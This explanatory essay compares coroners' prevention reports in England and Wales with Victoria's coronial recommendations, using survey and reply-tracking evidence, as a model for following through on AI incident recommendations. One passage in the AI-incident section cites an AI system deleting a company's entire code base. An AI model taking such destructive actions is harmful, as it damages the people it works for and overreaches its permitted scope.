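# Coroners' prevention reports and follow-through on AI incident recommendations

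## What coroners' prevention reports are and why they matter for AI incidents

A coroner is an official who investigates sudden, violent or unexplained deaths. In England and Wales, coroners are judges, and a coroner who finds a hazard that could cause more deaths must by law warn an organisation able to reduce it. Officials call this warning a Prevention of Future Deaths (PFD) report or a Regulation 28 report, or prevention report for short. *What happens to coroners’ recommendations for improving public health and safety?* (Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) lists Australia, New Zealand, Ireland and most Canadian provinces among the other places where coroners may recommend ways to make the public safer.

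All of these coroners can establish exactly why somebody died and still change nothing, because they can rarely remove the cause themselves. The organisation that can remove it may think the coroner is wrong, or may agree but never act. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, killed six people. When a public inquiry later examined the far deadlier fire at Grenfell Tower, its lawyers questioned a civil servant at length about the evidence on building regulations that he had given at the Lakanal House inquest. Inside Housing's *Senior official said government did not need to kiss the backside* takes its headline from a senior official's remark about the Lakanal House coroner. The remark was crude but close to accurate as a description of the law, which required the government to answer the coroner but not to act.

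Follow-through means that after a warning is sent, the recipient replies and acts, someone else checks that the action was taken and works, and someone raises the matter again if not.

### From an inquest to a warning

An inquest is a coroner's public hearing into a death. Kirton-Darling (2023) explains in *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision* that the coroner or a jury must answer who the person was and how, when and where they died, but cannot decide civil liability or name anyone as criminally liable. The question of how someone died can be interpreted broadly. When two-year-old Awaab Ishak died because of mould in his family's housing association home, the coroner found that the mould had required a more active response and that it was unfair to blame the family.

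Coroners have wide discretion over how far to look, and they will not issue a warning about a hazard they don't examine. Jodey Whiting died in 2017, shortly after officials wrongly stopped her benefits. By her mother's account, the inquest lasted 37 minutes and the coroner said that questioning the benefits department's decisions was outside the court's remit. The Court of Appeal later ruled in favour of a new inquest.

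Prevention reports are fairly rare. The government's *Coroners statistics 2025* records 39,100 inquest conclusions and 654 prevention reports for the year, or roughly one report for every sixty conclusions.

The *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* requires a coroner to send a prevention report when two conditions are met. Something in the investigation must give the coroner a concern that circumstances creating a risk of other deaths will arise or continue. The coroner must also think that somebody should act to remove those circumstances or reduce the risk. Until 2013, coroners had the power to report but no duty to do so.

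The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths* gives the fullest account of how the test works in practice. It is the May 2026 guidance from the Chief Coroner, the judge who leads the coroners of England and Wales. The bar for a concern is fairly low, and the hazard need not have contributed to the death under investigation. After the Grenfell Tower fire, for example, the coroner's report covered the survivors' emotional trauma, among other matters. The opinion that somebody should act is much more personal. The High Court held in 2022 that two coroners could reach opposite opinions on the same facts without either being wrong. A coroner may also consider whether the recipient has any realistic prospect of acting, including whether it has the money.

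This makes the number of prevention reports a poor measure of the number of hazards. The reports also tend to leave out hazards that organisations fix promptly, because a coroner should not send one if the organisation has already dealt with the risk by the time the inquest ends, unless the fix is incomplete or other organisations need to learn from it. As a result, the reports probably make recipients look slower to act than they are.

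Next the coroner chooses a recipient. Under the Act, this is a person or organisation that the coroner believes "may have power to take such action". The Chief Coroner advises coroners to choose someone senior enough to have that power. If a hospital has fixed its own procedures but other hospitals could have the same fault, the coroner can send the report to a national body or a regulator instead. A coroner can also name several recipients.

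The standard form, the Chief Coroner's *Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), allows 250 words for the concerns and suggests no more than 500 for the circumstances of the death. Coroners should usually send the report within ten working days of the end of the inquest, or earlier if the danger is urgent. But an inquest takes about 31 weeks on average, so even a report sent on time can arrive many months after the death.

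### What the recipient has to write back

The recipient then has 56 days to reply in writing. *The Coroners (Investigations) Regulations 2013* allow the coroner to extend this deadline, even after it has passed. The reply must either give details of the action taken or planned, with a timetable, or explain why no action is planned.

A reply to a coroner's prevention report can list actions that the report did not cause. The regulations require the reply to cover action "whether in response to the report or otherwise", by the recipient or someone else. So a hospital that retrained its nurses because of its own internal review, long before it heard from the coroner, can properly list the retraining. If the reply is accurate, it shows that the training took place, but not whether the coroner had anything to do with it. Researchers who want to know whether prevention reports work have to separate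 these two cases. A recommendation is implemented if the recipient acted because of it, and overtaken if the recipient took the same action for another reason, usually beforehand.

The Chief Coroner's optional reply form, *Responses to a Report to Prevent Future Death* (2026), has boxes for action taken and further action proposed, but none for the timetable that the regulations require. This looks like an unfortunate oversight, because promises without dates are very hard to check.

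Both documents then go to the Chief Coroner, who normally puts them online. The regulations permit publication but do not require it. The Chief Coroner's *Prevention of Future Deaths Reports Publication Policy* (2026) sets a presumption in favour of publishing, based on open justice and the value of outside scrutiny, which lets readers spot themes across cases and hold organisations to their promises. The Chief Coroner removes the names of living people and details that could help someone to cause a death, such as the mechanism of a suicide. She may also refuse to publish a reply that a recipient has used to attack the coroner's decision to send the report.

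Every six months, the Chief Coroner publishes a list of recipients who missed the deadline. The 30 June 2026 list, in *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026), includes NHS England and Cornwall Council. Recipients are removed from the list if they reply late.

### Where the coroner's power ends

Under the Chief Coroner's guidance, a coroner should raise concerns but not prescribe solutions. A coroner may propose that a hospital review its protocol for a certain drug, but should not suggest what the review ought to conclude. This follows a 1996 court decision that the coroner should identify the problem and leave the remedy to the organisation. The limit is reasonable, as the coroner has seen one death in detail and the hospital has to run a whole ward. But because the coroner does not say what to do, nobody can later check whether the hospital did it.

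A coroner's job on a report ends once it has been sent, and pressing for a missing reply or asking for more detail in a vague one would exceed the coroner's powers. If no reply comes, the coroner can write to the bereaved family, in neutral terms, to say that the recipient is in breach of the law. The coroner can copy the letter to the recipient, which the Chief Coroner thinks might prompt a late answer. The coroner can also send an inadequate reply to a regulator or national body that may find it useful. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs* add that coroners do not assess whether a reply is adequate and cannot penalise a recipient for a poor or absent one.

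A prevention report requires its recipients only to reply in writing within 56 days. This duty to reply is easy to mistake for a duty to act.

The law does not make anyone in particular responsible for holding organisations to their promises, and the Chief Coroner does not claim that role. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Update on categorisation of Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports*, she announced that her office would stop sorting the reports into categories, because coroners are judges and analysing themes or policy is not their work. Using the lessons is left to government departments and other bodies. How often recipients reply at all has varied considerably.

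### Victoria, where coroners do recommend

Coroners in the Australian state of Victoria issue recommendations, which propose specific actions to a named body. The Coroners Court of Victoria's *Recommendations Report* (2026) includes one made after the death of a young person known as TK. The coroner recommended that the state's Chief Psychiatrist consider extending a 2012 guideline on sexual safety in psychiatric wards to also cover patients who might go home to sexually unsafe surroundings. A coroner in England could have described that danger but should not have suggested extending the guideline. Victorian coroners made 239 recommendations in the year to September 2025.

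Under section 72 of the state's Coroners Act 2008, a public authority or other entity that receives a recommendation must reply in writing within three months, stating what action, if any, it has taken or will take. The court publishes the replies online. Ministers are exempt, though the law firm Lander & Rogers' *Coronial jurisdiction in focus* notes that they often reply anyway. Sutherland and colleagues surveyed only organisations that had to reply, and five of the 90 that took part were private companies, so the duty seems to cover private companies too. This matters for any comparison with AI developers, most of which are private.

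| | England and Wales | Victoria |
|---|---|---|
| What the coroner sends | Concerns, without a remedy | Recommendations for specific action |
| Time to reply | 56 days, which the coroner can extend | Three months |
| Who must reply | Any recipient | Public authorities and entities, but not ministers |
| Duty to act | None | None |

Sutherland and colleagues found that recipients had implemented 60 of 164 recommendations, so a specific recommendation and a compulsory reply did not guarantee action. In The Greens' *Coronial recommendations*, the politician who moved the amendment behind the duty to reply describes asking ministers why certain recommendations had led to no action. In some cases, the politician was told to look up the department's written reply on the court's website. That reply was already available, but the politician wanted to know whether anyone had done what it promised.

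### From deaths to AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. This follows the working definition that Wei and Heim (2026) give in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They found no consensus on the term as of July 2025. Under this definition, a flaw in a system becomes an incident only when it leads to an event that harms somebody or could have.

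An AI incident investigation is an inquiry into how and why an incident happened. People often confuse it with reporting the incident and with two later steps, recommending changes and following through on them. One harm Wei and Heim mention is an AI system accidentally deleting all of a company's code. *Reporting* would mean telling a regulator or a public database about the deletion. *Investigating* would mean finding out why the system did it, which requires the logs, the system's permissions at the time, and probably the engineers who set it up. *Recommending* would mean proposing a specific change to a named body, for instance that the developer make the system ask a human before it deletes anything. *Following through* would mean getting the developer's answer, checking that the new safeguard exists and stops deletions, and going back to the developer or to someone more powerful if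 it doesn't.

So far most of the effort has gone into reporting. A few governments already require some reports by law, and volunteers run public incident databases, though according to Wei and Heim these often lack the information needed to learn from the incidents. Only one of the seven dimensions in Wei and Heim's own framework covers what happens after a report comes in. Its options are sharing information, disclosing it, auditing and regulatory action, but not a recommendation that the developer must answer by a deadline. That omission is understandable in a paper about reporting systems, but it shows how little thought has gone into the later steps.

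Coroners have been working on those later steps for years, and several features make them a useful comparison. They are independent, and even the Chief Coroner cannot interfere with a coroner's decision to send a report. Their reports are advisory, and an AI incident investigator's might well be too, like those of the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States, which investigates transport accidents and has no regulatory authority. They work case by case, asking what one event reveals about the next, as an AI investigator would have to. They have also left a large public record, which grows by hundreds of reports each year. Anyone can search the full text of reports published since January 2023, and researchers can read what recipients wrote back. Some reports concern the technology industry. Kirton-Darling includes the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old whose inquest focused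 on the role of social media and led to a prevention report.

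## The view that a published reply is enough

In early 2016 a politician in Victoria asked the state's Attorney-General to consider setting up a body to monitor whether organisations carried out coroners' recommendations. The Attorney-General thought the existing system was good enough because it ensured that recommendations were "appropriately considered". In the answer, which The Greens published, the Attorney-General argued that the three-month deadline creates transparency and puts pressure on authorities to respond promptly. The Attorney-General also cited the Ombudsman's power to investigate public authorities and the work of the Coroners Prevention Unit, a specialist team at the court that helped coroners write feasible recommendations and studied the effects of some that recipients had implemented.

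That is a modest claim, since an organisation can consider a recommendation appropriately and still not carry it out. But there are decent reasons to ask only for a reply.

### Why not demand more?

One reason is that the coroner often knows less than the recipient. The Parliament of Victoria Law Reform Committee's *Coroners Act 1985* (2006), a review that argued for compulsory replies, gives an example. In 2005 Victoria's State Coroner recommended that the government consider limiting how many passengers a probationary driver could carry. The Premier and the transport minister objected that a limit could jeopardise the designated-driver policy, in which one person stays sober and drives the others home. If the coroner could have ordered the limit, it might have prevented some crashes among new drivers but caused others among drunk drivers. A written reply lets the recipient explain such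 problems, and the coroner can learn from it.

Medicine raises the same difficulty. The committee warned that a coroner who relies on one expert may recommend a practice that other reasonable doctors reject. Two coroners may also make different recommendations about the same hazard. Almost all the witnesses who addressed the issue wanted compulsory replies, but the evidence was strongly against giving coroners the power to enforce their recommendations.

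Making coroners responsible for getting their recommendations carried out could also compromise their independence, because they would have a stake in the result and might start to recommend whatever the organisation is likely to accept. Victoria's Medical Practitioners Board told the state parliament's Law Reform Committee that ongoing monitoring would fundamentally change the coroner's traditional role. Jacinta Heffey, a former coroner, went further and opposed compulsory replies altogether. She thought the State Coroner might lack the information to assess them, and could be embarrassed if somebody later died in a similar way that no recommendation had covered.

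Replies are also cheap to prepare. When Sutherland and colleagues asked Victorian recipients what their response had cost, 71 of 90 estimated less than $20,000, including 20 that estimated zero, and one estimated more than $100,000. Monitoring beyond a reply requires somebody to ask for updates, chase the organisations that don't send them and assess the updates that arrive. The Parliament of Victoria Law Reform Committee expected this to take a lot of resources and to depend on organisations' flattering accounts of themselves. Because recommendations are voluntary, it thought that further monitoring could only amount to "a continuing public airing of non-compliance". If publicity is the only penalty available, a published reply already provides some of it with far fewer resources.

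The pressure therefore has to come from reputation. If a hospital under a reply duty doesn't want to follow a recommendation, somebody there still has to make a decision and put it in a letter that anyone can read next to the recommendation. If another patient dies in the same way, the family's lawyer can find that letter in a few minutes. A sensible manager anticipates this and either acts or makes sure the hospital has a good reason not to.

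Before Victoria had a reply duty, the Coroner's Office told the committee that the risk of bad publicity was the only incentive to act on recommendations. That incentive was presumably stronger for deaths that interested journalists. Heffey was content to rely on it, and wrote that the greatest incentive should be "public odium" if an organisation ignored a recommendation and somebody else died. A reply duty should make that odium more reliable, because it puts the organisation's decision on the record before the next death.

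Experience in the Northern Territory, which had recently required government agencies to reply, seemed to support this. Its deputy coroner, Helen Roberts, told the committee that agencies now answered every recommendation, usually with a considered letter rather than a standard one. She said the coroner had also become more careful, and generally made recommendations only after a public inquest where the agencies could comment on them. This is weak evidence that the system worked, because Roberts was describing her own office, but more careful recommendations are a plausible benefit of compulsory replies and have little to do with shaming anyone.

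Bereaved families were less satisfied. Margrit Kaufmann, who gave evidence about the death of a man named Mark, said he might still be alive if the police had heeded recommendations from previous inquests, and she wanted recommendations to be enforceable. Whether a public reply would be enough in such a case depends on what organisations do when they have to send one.

### Who answered the Victorian survey

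Sutherland and colleagues surveyed organisations that received recommendations in the first 33 months of Victoria's reply duty, from November 2009 to July 2012. They thought the official replies could be unclear, so they instead looked for the most senior person in each organisation who knew directly what it had done, and promised confidentiality. They waited at least six months after each recommendation before asking, and 13 months on average.

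Coroners had sent recommendations to 228 recipients in 146 cases during that time (an organisation counts once for each case in which it appears). The researchers invited 153 of the 228 to take part. They left out 22 because the right person had already completed two surveys, 13 that had received recommendations by mistake, and three that shared more than 50 recommendations from a single case. They also left out two whose response another organisation had taken over, and one company that had gone into administration.

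The remaining 34 exclusions are more worrying. They came from three organisations that opted out before the survey began. These organisations had received recommendations in an average of about eleven cases each, which put them among the most frequent recipients. They may have been very good or very bad at acting on recommendations, and the survey can't show which. It also covered only recipients that had replied to the coroner in writing, so it misses any organisation that ignored the duty to reply altogether.

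Of the 153 recipients invited, 90 (59%) responded. The researchers found no significant differences in type, size or location between respondents and non-respondents, although the sample may have been too small to detect some differences. Most respondents were public bodies, including 25 statutory authorities or regulators and 22 government departments, and 64 of the 90 had more than 200 staff. The 164 recommendations they had received came from 74 cases involving 86 deaths, most often from transport, complications of health care or drowning.

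### What the recipients did

Recipients had implemented 60 of the 164 recommendations (37%). They had taken the action recommended in another 59 (36%) for some other reason, and they rejected the remaining 45 (27%). In their discussion, the researchers mistakenly put the rejected share at just over a third, although their own results give 45 of 164.

The researchers stress that recipients implemented only a third of the recommendations. A defender of the reply duty could answer that in nearly three quarters of cases the recommended action had happened or was at least on its way. Both descriptions are fair, but only the lower figure is much help in judging what the recommendations achieved.

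For nine of the 60 recommendations, the recipient had decided to implement the recommendation but was still working out how. Among the rest, recipients most often introduced education or training (36 of the 60) or changed policies, procedures or standards (28), and some did both. They modified equipment or a product for only five. This partly reflects what coroners asked for, since their recommendations often concerned education and procedures. An outsider would struggle to check much of this action, because it is much harder to find out whether a training course changed what nurses do than to see whether a council has put a fence around a pool.

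Most of the action was also fairly cheap. Of 74 recipients that had implemented at least some of their recommendations, 42 estimated the cost at under $50,000, 11 at between $50,000 and $500,000, and one at over $1 million.

The researchers asked how important various considerations had been in each decision, and respondents could rate several as important.

| Decision | Consideration | Recommendations for which it was important |
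|---|---|---|
| Implemented (60) | Preventing future injury or death | 56 |
| | Reputational implications of not acting | 37 |
| | Knowing that the reply was compulsory and online | 31 |
| | Legal implications of not acting | 25 |
| | Knowing that the recommendation was online | 22 |
| Rejected (45) | Not logistically viable | 18 |
| | Not relevant to the organisation's business or operations | 16 |
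| | Not economically viable | 11 |
| | Not clear | 3 |

The reasons for rejection fit the idea that recipients know things that coroners don't. Recipients said they understood what the coroner wanted for 153 of the 164 recommendations, but they sometimes thought it unworkable or irrelevant to what they did. But an organisation that didn't want to spend the money could have given the same reasons. Sutherland and colleagues did not check the claims, and they point out that a measure can be worth its cost to society without being worth it to the organisation that has to pay. In those cases, the recipient's better knowledge of its own operations is little reason to defer to its decision.

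The totals also need some caution, because respondents were describing their own organisations' conduct after somebody had died and, even in confidence, had a reason to make it look better than it was. The researchers therefore treat the shares of implemented and overtaken recommendations as upper bounds, and the share of rejected ones as a lower bound. They add that the duty to reply makes their uptake figure a kind of "best case" for other places.

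That last remark assumes that the duty helps, which the survey could not establish. Every recipient was under the duty, so there was no comparison group, and earlier surveys used methods too different to provide one. Without the duty, recipients might have implemented 60 recommendations, or only 30. The researchers state that they were not evaluating the regime.

### Did reputation do the work?

Reputation was important for 37 of the 60 implemented recommendations, and the compulsory online reply for 31. These figures are the best evidence for the reputation argument. People don't usually volunteer that they fixed a danger partly to avoid looking bad, so the true numbers may well be higher.

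But a consideration can be important without changing the decision. Respondents also cited preventing injury or death for 56 of the 60, and nobody asked what they would have done if the reply had been private. The researchers report how important reputation was only for recommendations that recipients implemented. If managers who rejected recommendations worried about their reputations just as much, reputation doesn't explain why some organisations acted and others didn't.

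Legal implications also mattered for 25 of the 60, which is a little odd given that the law did not require anyone to act. Some respondents may reasonably have feared a lawsuit if another person died, and some may have misunderstood the duty. Either way, part of the pressure came from the courts rather than public opinion.

Of the 90 recipients, 83 thought it a good idea to publish coroners' findings and recommendations, 78 to publish the replies, and 67 to make replies compulsory. This could mean that most organisations behave well and like to be seen doing so. It could also mean that publishing a reply is little burden to them, and so would do little to change their behaviour.

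They were less positive about the recommendations themselves. Only 52 thought the ones they had received were appropriate, 54 found them useful to their organisation, and 45 expected them to prevent deaths and injuries. Fewer than half, 43, thought the new regime would reduce deaths and injuries in the long run. Recipients that had implemented recommendations were much more positive. Of the 57 in this group, 43 found the recommendations useful and 32 expected the regime to reduce deaths and injuries. Of the other 33, 11 found the recommendations useful and 11 expected the regime to reduce deaths and injuries. Perhaps organisations act on advice that they find useful, or perhaps people who have made the effort to follow advice are more inclined to think it was good.

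### Recommendations that came too late

Recommendations in the survey arrived an average of 34.8 months after the death. The Parliament of Victoria Law Reform Committee had worried about delays like this before the duty existed. It quoted Ian Freckelton and David Ranson, who wrote a book on coroners' inquests, as saying that delay "takes the sting out of recommendations" because recipients can dismiss them as being about different times. More seriously, other people may die in the same way before the coroner finishes.

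The average wait was 34 months for overtaken recommendations and 35 months for both implemented and rejected ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Delay may still explain why recipients had so often acted already. When recommendations typically take years, most organisations have time to act first, whether their own case took two years or four. Testing this explanation fairly would require a good number of recommendations that arrived within weeks.

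Poor communication probably explains some of the overlap. Only 53 of the 90 recipients said they had a chance to give the coroner information during the investigation, and 40 of those felt that the coroner had taken their views into account. In some of the other cases, the coroner might have learned from a phone call that the work was already done.

Defenders of coroners have a good answer to the complaint that so many recommendations were redundant. An organisation that knows a coroner is looking into a death may fix the problem before the inquest, in which case the investigation worked. The survey offers some support for this. Respondents said that the coroner's investigation had prompted them to act in 12 of the 59 overtaken cases, and that they had anticipated the recommendations in six. They more often cited their own internal investigation (28) or the death itself (24). Because they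 could name more than one prompt, the coroner's involvement accounts, by their reckoning, for at most 18 of the 59 cases. The researchers accept that respondents may have underestimated the coroner's influence. A hospital might, for example, investigate itself more thoroughly if it expects awkward questions at an inquest.

Even so, this does little to support the case for published replies. The duty to reply begins only when a recommendation arrives, so an organisation that acted during the investigation was responding to the investigation. It might have acted early to have something good to report in its reply, but the six cases of anticipation are the only hint of that.

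Victorian coroners may be quicker now. According to the Coroners Court of Victoria's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025), 79.1% of investigations took less than 12 months. But this figure covers every investigation, and very few involve an inquest. Three quarters of the recommendations in the survey came from inquest cases, which probably take much longer.

### What the letters made clear

Publicity can put pressure on an organisation only if readers can tell from its reply what it has done. Sutherland, Kemp and Studdert (2016), in *Mandatory responses to public health and safety recommendations issued by coroners*, analysed the replies from the first three years of the Victorian duty. Organisations appeared to take the duty seriously, as most replies reached the court within the three months allowed and were signed by someone in senior or executive management.

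However, the researchers examined 282 pairs of recommendations and replies and found that only 44% of the replies stated explicitly whether the organisation had acted or would act, which was the one thing the law required them to contain. Ambiguous replies were strongly associated with a failure to implement the recommendation.

A suspicious reader can therefore learn something from a vague letter, but it's difficult to shame an organisation when the only evidence is a correlation. A journalist can much more easily write a story about a hospital that refused to follow a coroner's advice than about one that replied promptly and politely without mentioning any action. Publication seems to punish open refusal but not vagueness, which gives an organisation that doesn't want to act a good reason to be vague. Sutherland and colleagues concluded that the opacity of many letters was compromising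 the regime's purpose.

Someone who thinks a published reply is enough could accept all of this and ask only for better replies. A form that required a yes or no, a description of the action and a date would take almost no effort, and the coroner would still not interfere in how the recipient runs itself. The Coroners Court of Victoria has partly done this by labelling the outcome of each reply. For the recommendations that coroners made in the year to September 2025, it counted 147 replies that accepted a recommendation in full, 55 that accepted it in part or proposed an alternative, 64 that were still considering it and 18 that did not accept it. The duty to reply works very well at getting organisations to answer, as only one reply from any year was more than 12 months overdue.

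The labels still describe what organisations wrote, not what they did. For example, the court lists as accepted in full a recommendation, made after the death of the young person known as TK, that the Chief Psychiatrist consider extending a guideline on sexual safety. That acceptance commits the Chief Psychiatrist only to considering the extension. Outright refusals made up about 6% of the replies, whereas recipients in the confidential survey had rejected 27% of recommendations. The two figures come from different years and count different things, and coroners may be writing better recommendations now. But the gap is what one would expect if organisations were more willing to reject a coroner's recommendation in practice than in a published reply.

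The 64 replies that say a recommendation is still being considered are the hardest to defend. By the time of the court's count in April 2026, every one of those recommendations was more than six months old. An organisation can meet its deadline just by replying that it is considering the recommendation. According to The Greens, when Ian Gray retired as State Coroner in December 2015, he called for a system to track which recommendations organisations had implemented, because there was little or no follow-up after the first letter.

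## The view that someone must track and chase replies

England and Wales have no such system either, and nobody there is responsible for checking whether recipients did what they promised. Peter Thornton, Chief Coroner from 2012 to 2016, complained to The Times (2025) that "there's no national follow-up, there's no co-ordination".

Georgia Richards, an epidemiologist, founded the Preventable Deaths Tracker, a research project at King's College London that collects prevention reports and counts the replies. She told the newspaper that the lack of a system for spreading the lessons of inquests was "mind-blowing". Richards (2023) had already argued in *How do we know if a death was preventable?* that nothing ensures that recipients reply or act. INQUEST, a charity that supports bereaved people after state-related deaths, makes the same complaint. Another charity, Patient Safety Learning, has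 publicised both arguments on its website.

People who hold this view argue, against the previous one, that a published reply only creates pressure if somebody reads it. Somebody also has to notice when a reply is missing, remember what a hospital promised and ask about it a year later. In *Publication alone can't guarantee wider learning from student deaths*, Roberts (2026) asks who does this when a student dies; often it is the family. INQUEST's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill 2025* (2026), a briefing for MPs signed by 36 civil society organisations, argues that it is not enough to publish some of the information "and hope that it will be put to good use". The briefing adds that even real changes often don't last, because staff move on and the work gradually stops until somebody raises the problem again several years later. A better reply form wouldn't help much with that, since a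 letter written within 56 days can mostly describe plans.

The Lakanal House fire is INQUEST's most striking example. The government department concerned had a duty to reply to the coroner, but the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that it had no system for recording the recommendations it received and tracking what it did about them. The inquiry called this "obviously unsatisfactory".

### How the Tracker counts replies

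The judiciary has published prevention reports on its website since July 2013, but in a form that makes it hard to see trends. Richards and her colleagues therefore wrote a web scraper, a program that copies information from web pages. For each report, it records the date, the names of the dead person and the coroner, the coroner's area, the type of death, the recipients and a link. It had collected 4,001 reports by 22 June 2022, according to *Lessons from web scraping coroners' Prevention of Future Deaths reports* (2023).

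Researchers still have to open the cases on a given subject and note by hand who replied and when. Anis, Heneghan and colleagues (2021), in *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants*, classed replies as on time if they came within 56 days, late if they came afterwards, and overdue if they could not be found on the website. Dernie, France and colleagues (2023), in *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022*, used nearly the same method but allowed an extra week. "Overdue" is slightly misleading because it also covers replies that arrived but never appeared online.

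The Tracker also counts replies across the whole collection. In the count that The Times published in January 2025, 1,495 reports (28%) had no reply and another 741 (14%) had replies from only some of their recipients. The remaining reports, about 58%, had replies from every recipient. But INQUEST cites a 2023 Tracker count in which only 33% of reports had all the expected replies.

It's very unlikely that recipients improved that much. Reports added after June 2022 made up only about a quarter of the January 2025 total, so even if all of them had received full replies, the share would have reached only about 50%. Either many old replies appeared on the website years late, or the Tracker's counting method changed. Either way, these totals are a poor measure of how recipients behave.

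### Who replies and who doesn't

Anis and colleagues studied reports of deaths involving anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. They screened all 3,037 reports from July 2013 to December 2019 and found 113 in which somebody with cardiovascular disease had died because of an anticoagulant or the lack of one. Coroners had sent these reports out 181 times. The researchers found 72 replies (40%), most of them on time.

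| Recipient | Times sent a report | Replies published | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS trusts | 53 | 32 | 60% |
| Hospitals | 19 | 7 | 37% |
| General practices | 14 | 5 | 36% |
| Other NHS bodies | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| Government and local authorities | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| Regulators and professional bodies | 21 | 4 | 19% |
| Medical societies and royal colleges | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Care homes | 9 | 1 | 11% |
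| Private companies | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Others | 5 | 1 | 20% |

NHS trusts, which run local services, did much better than national bodies. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care providers, had published replies to two of the six reports sent to it, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance, to two of eight. These numbers are small, but the pattern is a concern because national bodies are the ones coroners can turn to when a hazard is widespread or a local reply is inadequate.

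Anis and colleagues suggest that some general practitioners didn't know about the duty to reply. Four reports to private companies are too few to show how companies behave.

A missing reply can also make it impossible to tell what a report achieved. In 2018 a coroner raised concerns in a case relevant to andexanet alfa, a drug that reverses the effects of some anticoagulants. NICE later appraised the drug and published guidance on it in May 2021, and hospitals began to introduce it. The coroner's report may have prompted some of this, but no reply from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency had been published, so Anis and colleagues could not say whether it had.

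The opioid study was larger and found a similar rate of published replies. Dernie and colleagues screened 3,897 reports up to February 2022 and found 219 about deaths involving opioids, which coroners had sent to recipients 360 times. Recipients had published replies online in 47% of cases (36% early or on time and 11% late).

The response rate was even lower for maternal deaths. The law firm Hill Dickinson's *The limits of PFD Reports* cites research in which 62% of these reports got no response, and concludes that organisations routinely failed to act on them. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a hospital can change its procedures without replying to the coroner, and a reply doesn't prove that anything changed. The research was also small, covering 29 reports and 53 recipients.

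Reply rates vary a lot even among organisations that do the same work under the same law. In the Preventable Deaths Tracker's *Deaths in the NHS* (2024), 67% of reports to the South East Coast and Yorkshire ambulance services had published replies, compared with 35% for the London Ambulance Service. London's rate may be lower because its managers were worse at replying or because its coroners were worse at passing the replies on.

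### Unpublished or never sent?

The Tracker can count a reply only after the coroner's office has forwarded it and the Chief Coroner's office has put it online. If either forgets, the recipient looks as if it broke the law. Both studies acknowledge this problem, and Dernie and colleagues write that less than half of recipients had responded "or have had their responses published".

Sometimes a report does not reach its recipient. In late 2025 the Education Secretary complained about the email address a coroner had used to contact her. The Chief Coroner, Alexia Durran, replied that coroners are chronically short of resources and that the right address can be hard to find, particularly if the recipient took no part in the inquest. In *Prevention of Future Deaths Report*, Durran (2025) promised to compile a list of addresses for organisations that often receive reports. The list is long overdue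 and would probably raise reply rates more than many more ambitious reforms.

The Chief Coroner's six-monthly list of non-replies avoids most of these problems, because her office includes a case only after the coroner's office has confirmed that no reply arrived. The list published in June 2026 has only three reports, down from nine in December 2025 and 12 in June 2025. The first list, which covers almost all of 2024, has 25, including one sent to Quora, the question-and-answer website, whose reply was due in June 2024.

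According to *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026) by the law firm Clyde & Co, the Chief Coroner's latest annual report counted 713 prevention reports in 2024, of which only 16 still had a reply outstanding. That is about 2%, compared with the 42% in the Tracker that had at least one reply missing. The firm concludes that failures to reply "sit at the margins of an otherwise broadly effective system".

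The official six-monthly tables contain 29 reports dated 2024, but the annual report has 16, perhaps because some recipients replied late and nobody updated the tables. The list also depends on coroners' offices noticing and confirming that a reply is missing, which an overworked office may not do. Still, 29 out of 713 is only about 4%. The Tracker's total covers reports since 2013 and the list covers only recent ones, so both could be accurate for their own periods. But a large share of the replies missing from the website were probably sent.

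This weakens a statistic that campaigners often use. If nearly every recipient now replies, a body that chased missing replies would have little to do. But Clyde & Co's conclusion that the system is broadly effective also goes too far, because a 98% reply rate shows only that organisations reply. Richards told The Times that after 5,000 reports in 12 years it was impossible to know what action might have followed any of them.

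### What the replies contain

In the research on maternal deaths that Hill Dickinson cites, 16 of the 20 organisations that replied reported changes, such as new local policies, more training or a commitment to hire more staff. These are their own accounts, and a hospital with nothing to report may be less likely to reply. Hiring midwives is also much harder than promising to hire them, so some of these commitments may not be met.

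INQUEST has a lower opinion of the replies. Its briefing describes them as "delayed, absent or formulaic", with too little detail to show that the organisation has thought about the death. It also quotes a coroner who told the BBC that recipients too often ignore or downplay the reports. INQUEST works with families whom the system has failed, so it probably sees the worst replies more often than the good ones. But the Victorian letters were also vague, which suggests the complaint is at least plausible.

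Some recipients dispute the report in their replies. In her November 2025 reply, the Education Secretary criticised the wording of a prevention report about Lucy-Anne Dyson. The inquest jury found that Dyson had died in a "prolonged, severe and brutal attack". In a letter on Christmas Eve, Durran explained the limits on what coroners and juries can say about a killing. She added that a prevention report "is not a political tool" and that ministers should not criticise judges' decisions. Durran published the Education Secretary's reply in full alongside her own letter.

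Durran was right about the law, and the public could read both sides. But her letter responds to the reply's criticism of the coroner and doesn't assess whether the department's plans would prevent deaths. This is consistent with her view of a judge's role, but it means she can publicly rebuke a recipient for being rude about a report without following up on a polite reply that promises nothing useful.

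Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?*, reviewed the published research on prevention reports in mental health and found only eight studies. The same problems came up across them, including poor communication between services, inadequate risk assessments, long waits and staff who didn't follow existing policies. Reply rates were as low as 58% in some studies. The researchers concluded that the reports identify problems well but that their effect on deaths is unclear, because nobody enforces them or tracks the outcomes. They recommend making it mandatory to monitor whether organisations carry out changes.

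They also argue that the recurrence of similar concerns over the years suggests limited preventive impact. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because coroners write reports about deaths that happened, and a hazard that still kills people will keep appearing even if earlier reports have halved the number of deaths. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how often the hazard killed people before and after a warning, and at places that received no warning. The review is better read as showing that hardly anybody has collected this evidence, which is a reason for tracking.

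### The proposed national oversight mechanism

INQUEST proposes a national oversight mechanism. Its *No more deaths* (2023) calls for a new independent public body to deal with recommendations from inquests, public inquiries, investigations and official reviews. In a briefing for the campaign, INQUEST (2023) said the body would collate the recommendations, analyse them and follow them up.

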